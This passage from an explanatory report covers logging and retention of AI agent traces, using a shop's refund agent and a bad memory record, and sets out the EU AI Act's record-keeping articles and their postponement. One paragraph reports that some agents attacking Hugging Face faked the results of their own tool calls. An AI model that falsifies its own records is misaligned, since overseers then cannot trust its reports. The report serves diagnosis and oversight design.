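Capture triggered by the final check keeps far less text than full capture and would still have caught the refund. But the program has to hold each run's text until the check finishes, so a crash may destroy it. The policy also fails when nobody notices the problem until later. If 30% of wrong refunds are discovered only when a customer complains weeks afterwards, the program will already have discarded their text.

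The shop could avoid most of these problems by keeping the compact fields for every run, holding the complete text of all runs for a limited period, and extending that period for any run that fails a check or prompts a complaint. It could also keep a small random sample of full runs for longer, to provide healthy cases for comparison. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend a default storage period that a company can extend for an investigation, and longer storage for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. They acknowledge that some customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, which can make a full investigation impossible.

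Complete traces also create a security risk, since they may contain customers' messages, passwords and access keys in one place. An article published by the CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, describes a team that runs agents in production. The team removes sensitive data from tool outputs before logging them, and writes every tool call and memory operation to a record that the system can add to but not edit. Removing credentials barely affects a diagnosis. Removing order references would hide the fault, so the shop would do better to hash them with a secret key.

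A record that nobody can edit is still wrong if it was false when written. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked the results of their own tool calls. The shop can guard against this by having the payment service keep its own record of each refund, which the agent can't write to.

The team in the CNCF article also sends its traces in the background, so the agent never waits for the tracing system. If that system is down, the team loses the traces and the agent carries on. That is reasonable for most steps, but for an irreversible action such as the refund, the shop might prefer to wait until it has saved the essential fields.

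### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

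Article 19, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. According to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. That document is unfinished company guidance and wrongly presents the biometric list as a minimum for all high-risk systems.

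None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the three articles, without changing their wording, through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission can limit some requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, where other EU law offers equivalent protection.

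The articles don't explicitly require the fields that diagnosis needs, and the appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. On a narrow reading, a log of times, step types and error statuses might serve the purposes in Article 12 by revealing that a system is causing harm. That log wouldn't show what the system chose or where its information came from. On a broader reading, a provider can't properly identify a risk without knowing its source, so the log would have to record much more.

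Technical standards may settle which records make a diagnosis trustworthy. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a broad reading where people and AI work together, and proposes recording who had authority at each point, when a person checked the system's work, how they repaired mistakes, and who made the final decision. These fields would help establish which safeguard should have stopped a failure, but they would be less useful for finding its origin. A record that a staff member approved the refund, for example, wouldn't show that R-1 came from the memory. The proposal's examples, an invented hiring process and a court case about Air Canada, illustrate the idea but don't test whether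 it improves diagnosis.

The six-month minimum may also be too short for slow faults. R-1 had been in the shop's memory for months before it caused the wrong refund. If the shop deleted its logs after six months, it might still have the record of the refund but not the record of the run that saved R-1. The amended Act lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain data, but such an order can't restore data they have already deleted.

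Rules on incident reports could give companies a stronger incentive to keep good records, depending on how the rules treat gaps in those records. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which called for the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable". Under that wording, a company that kept fewer records would have less to report.
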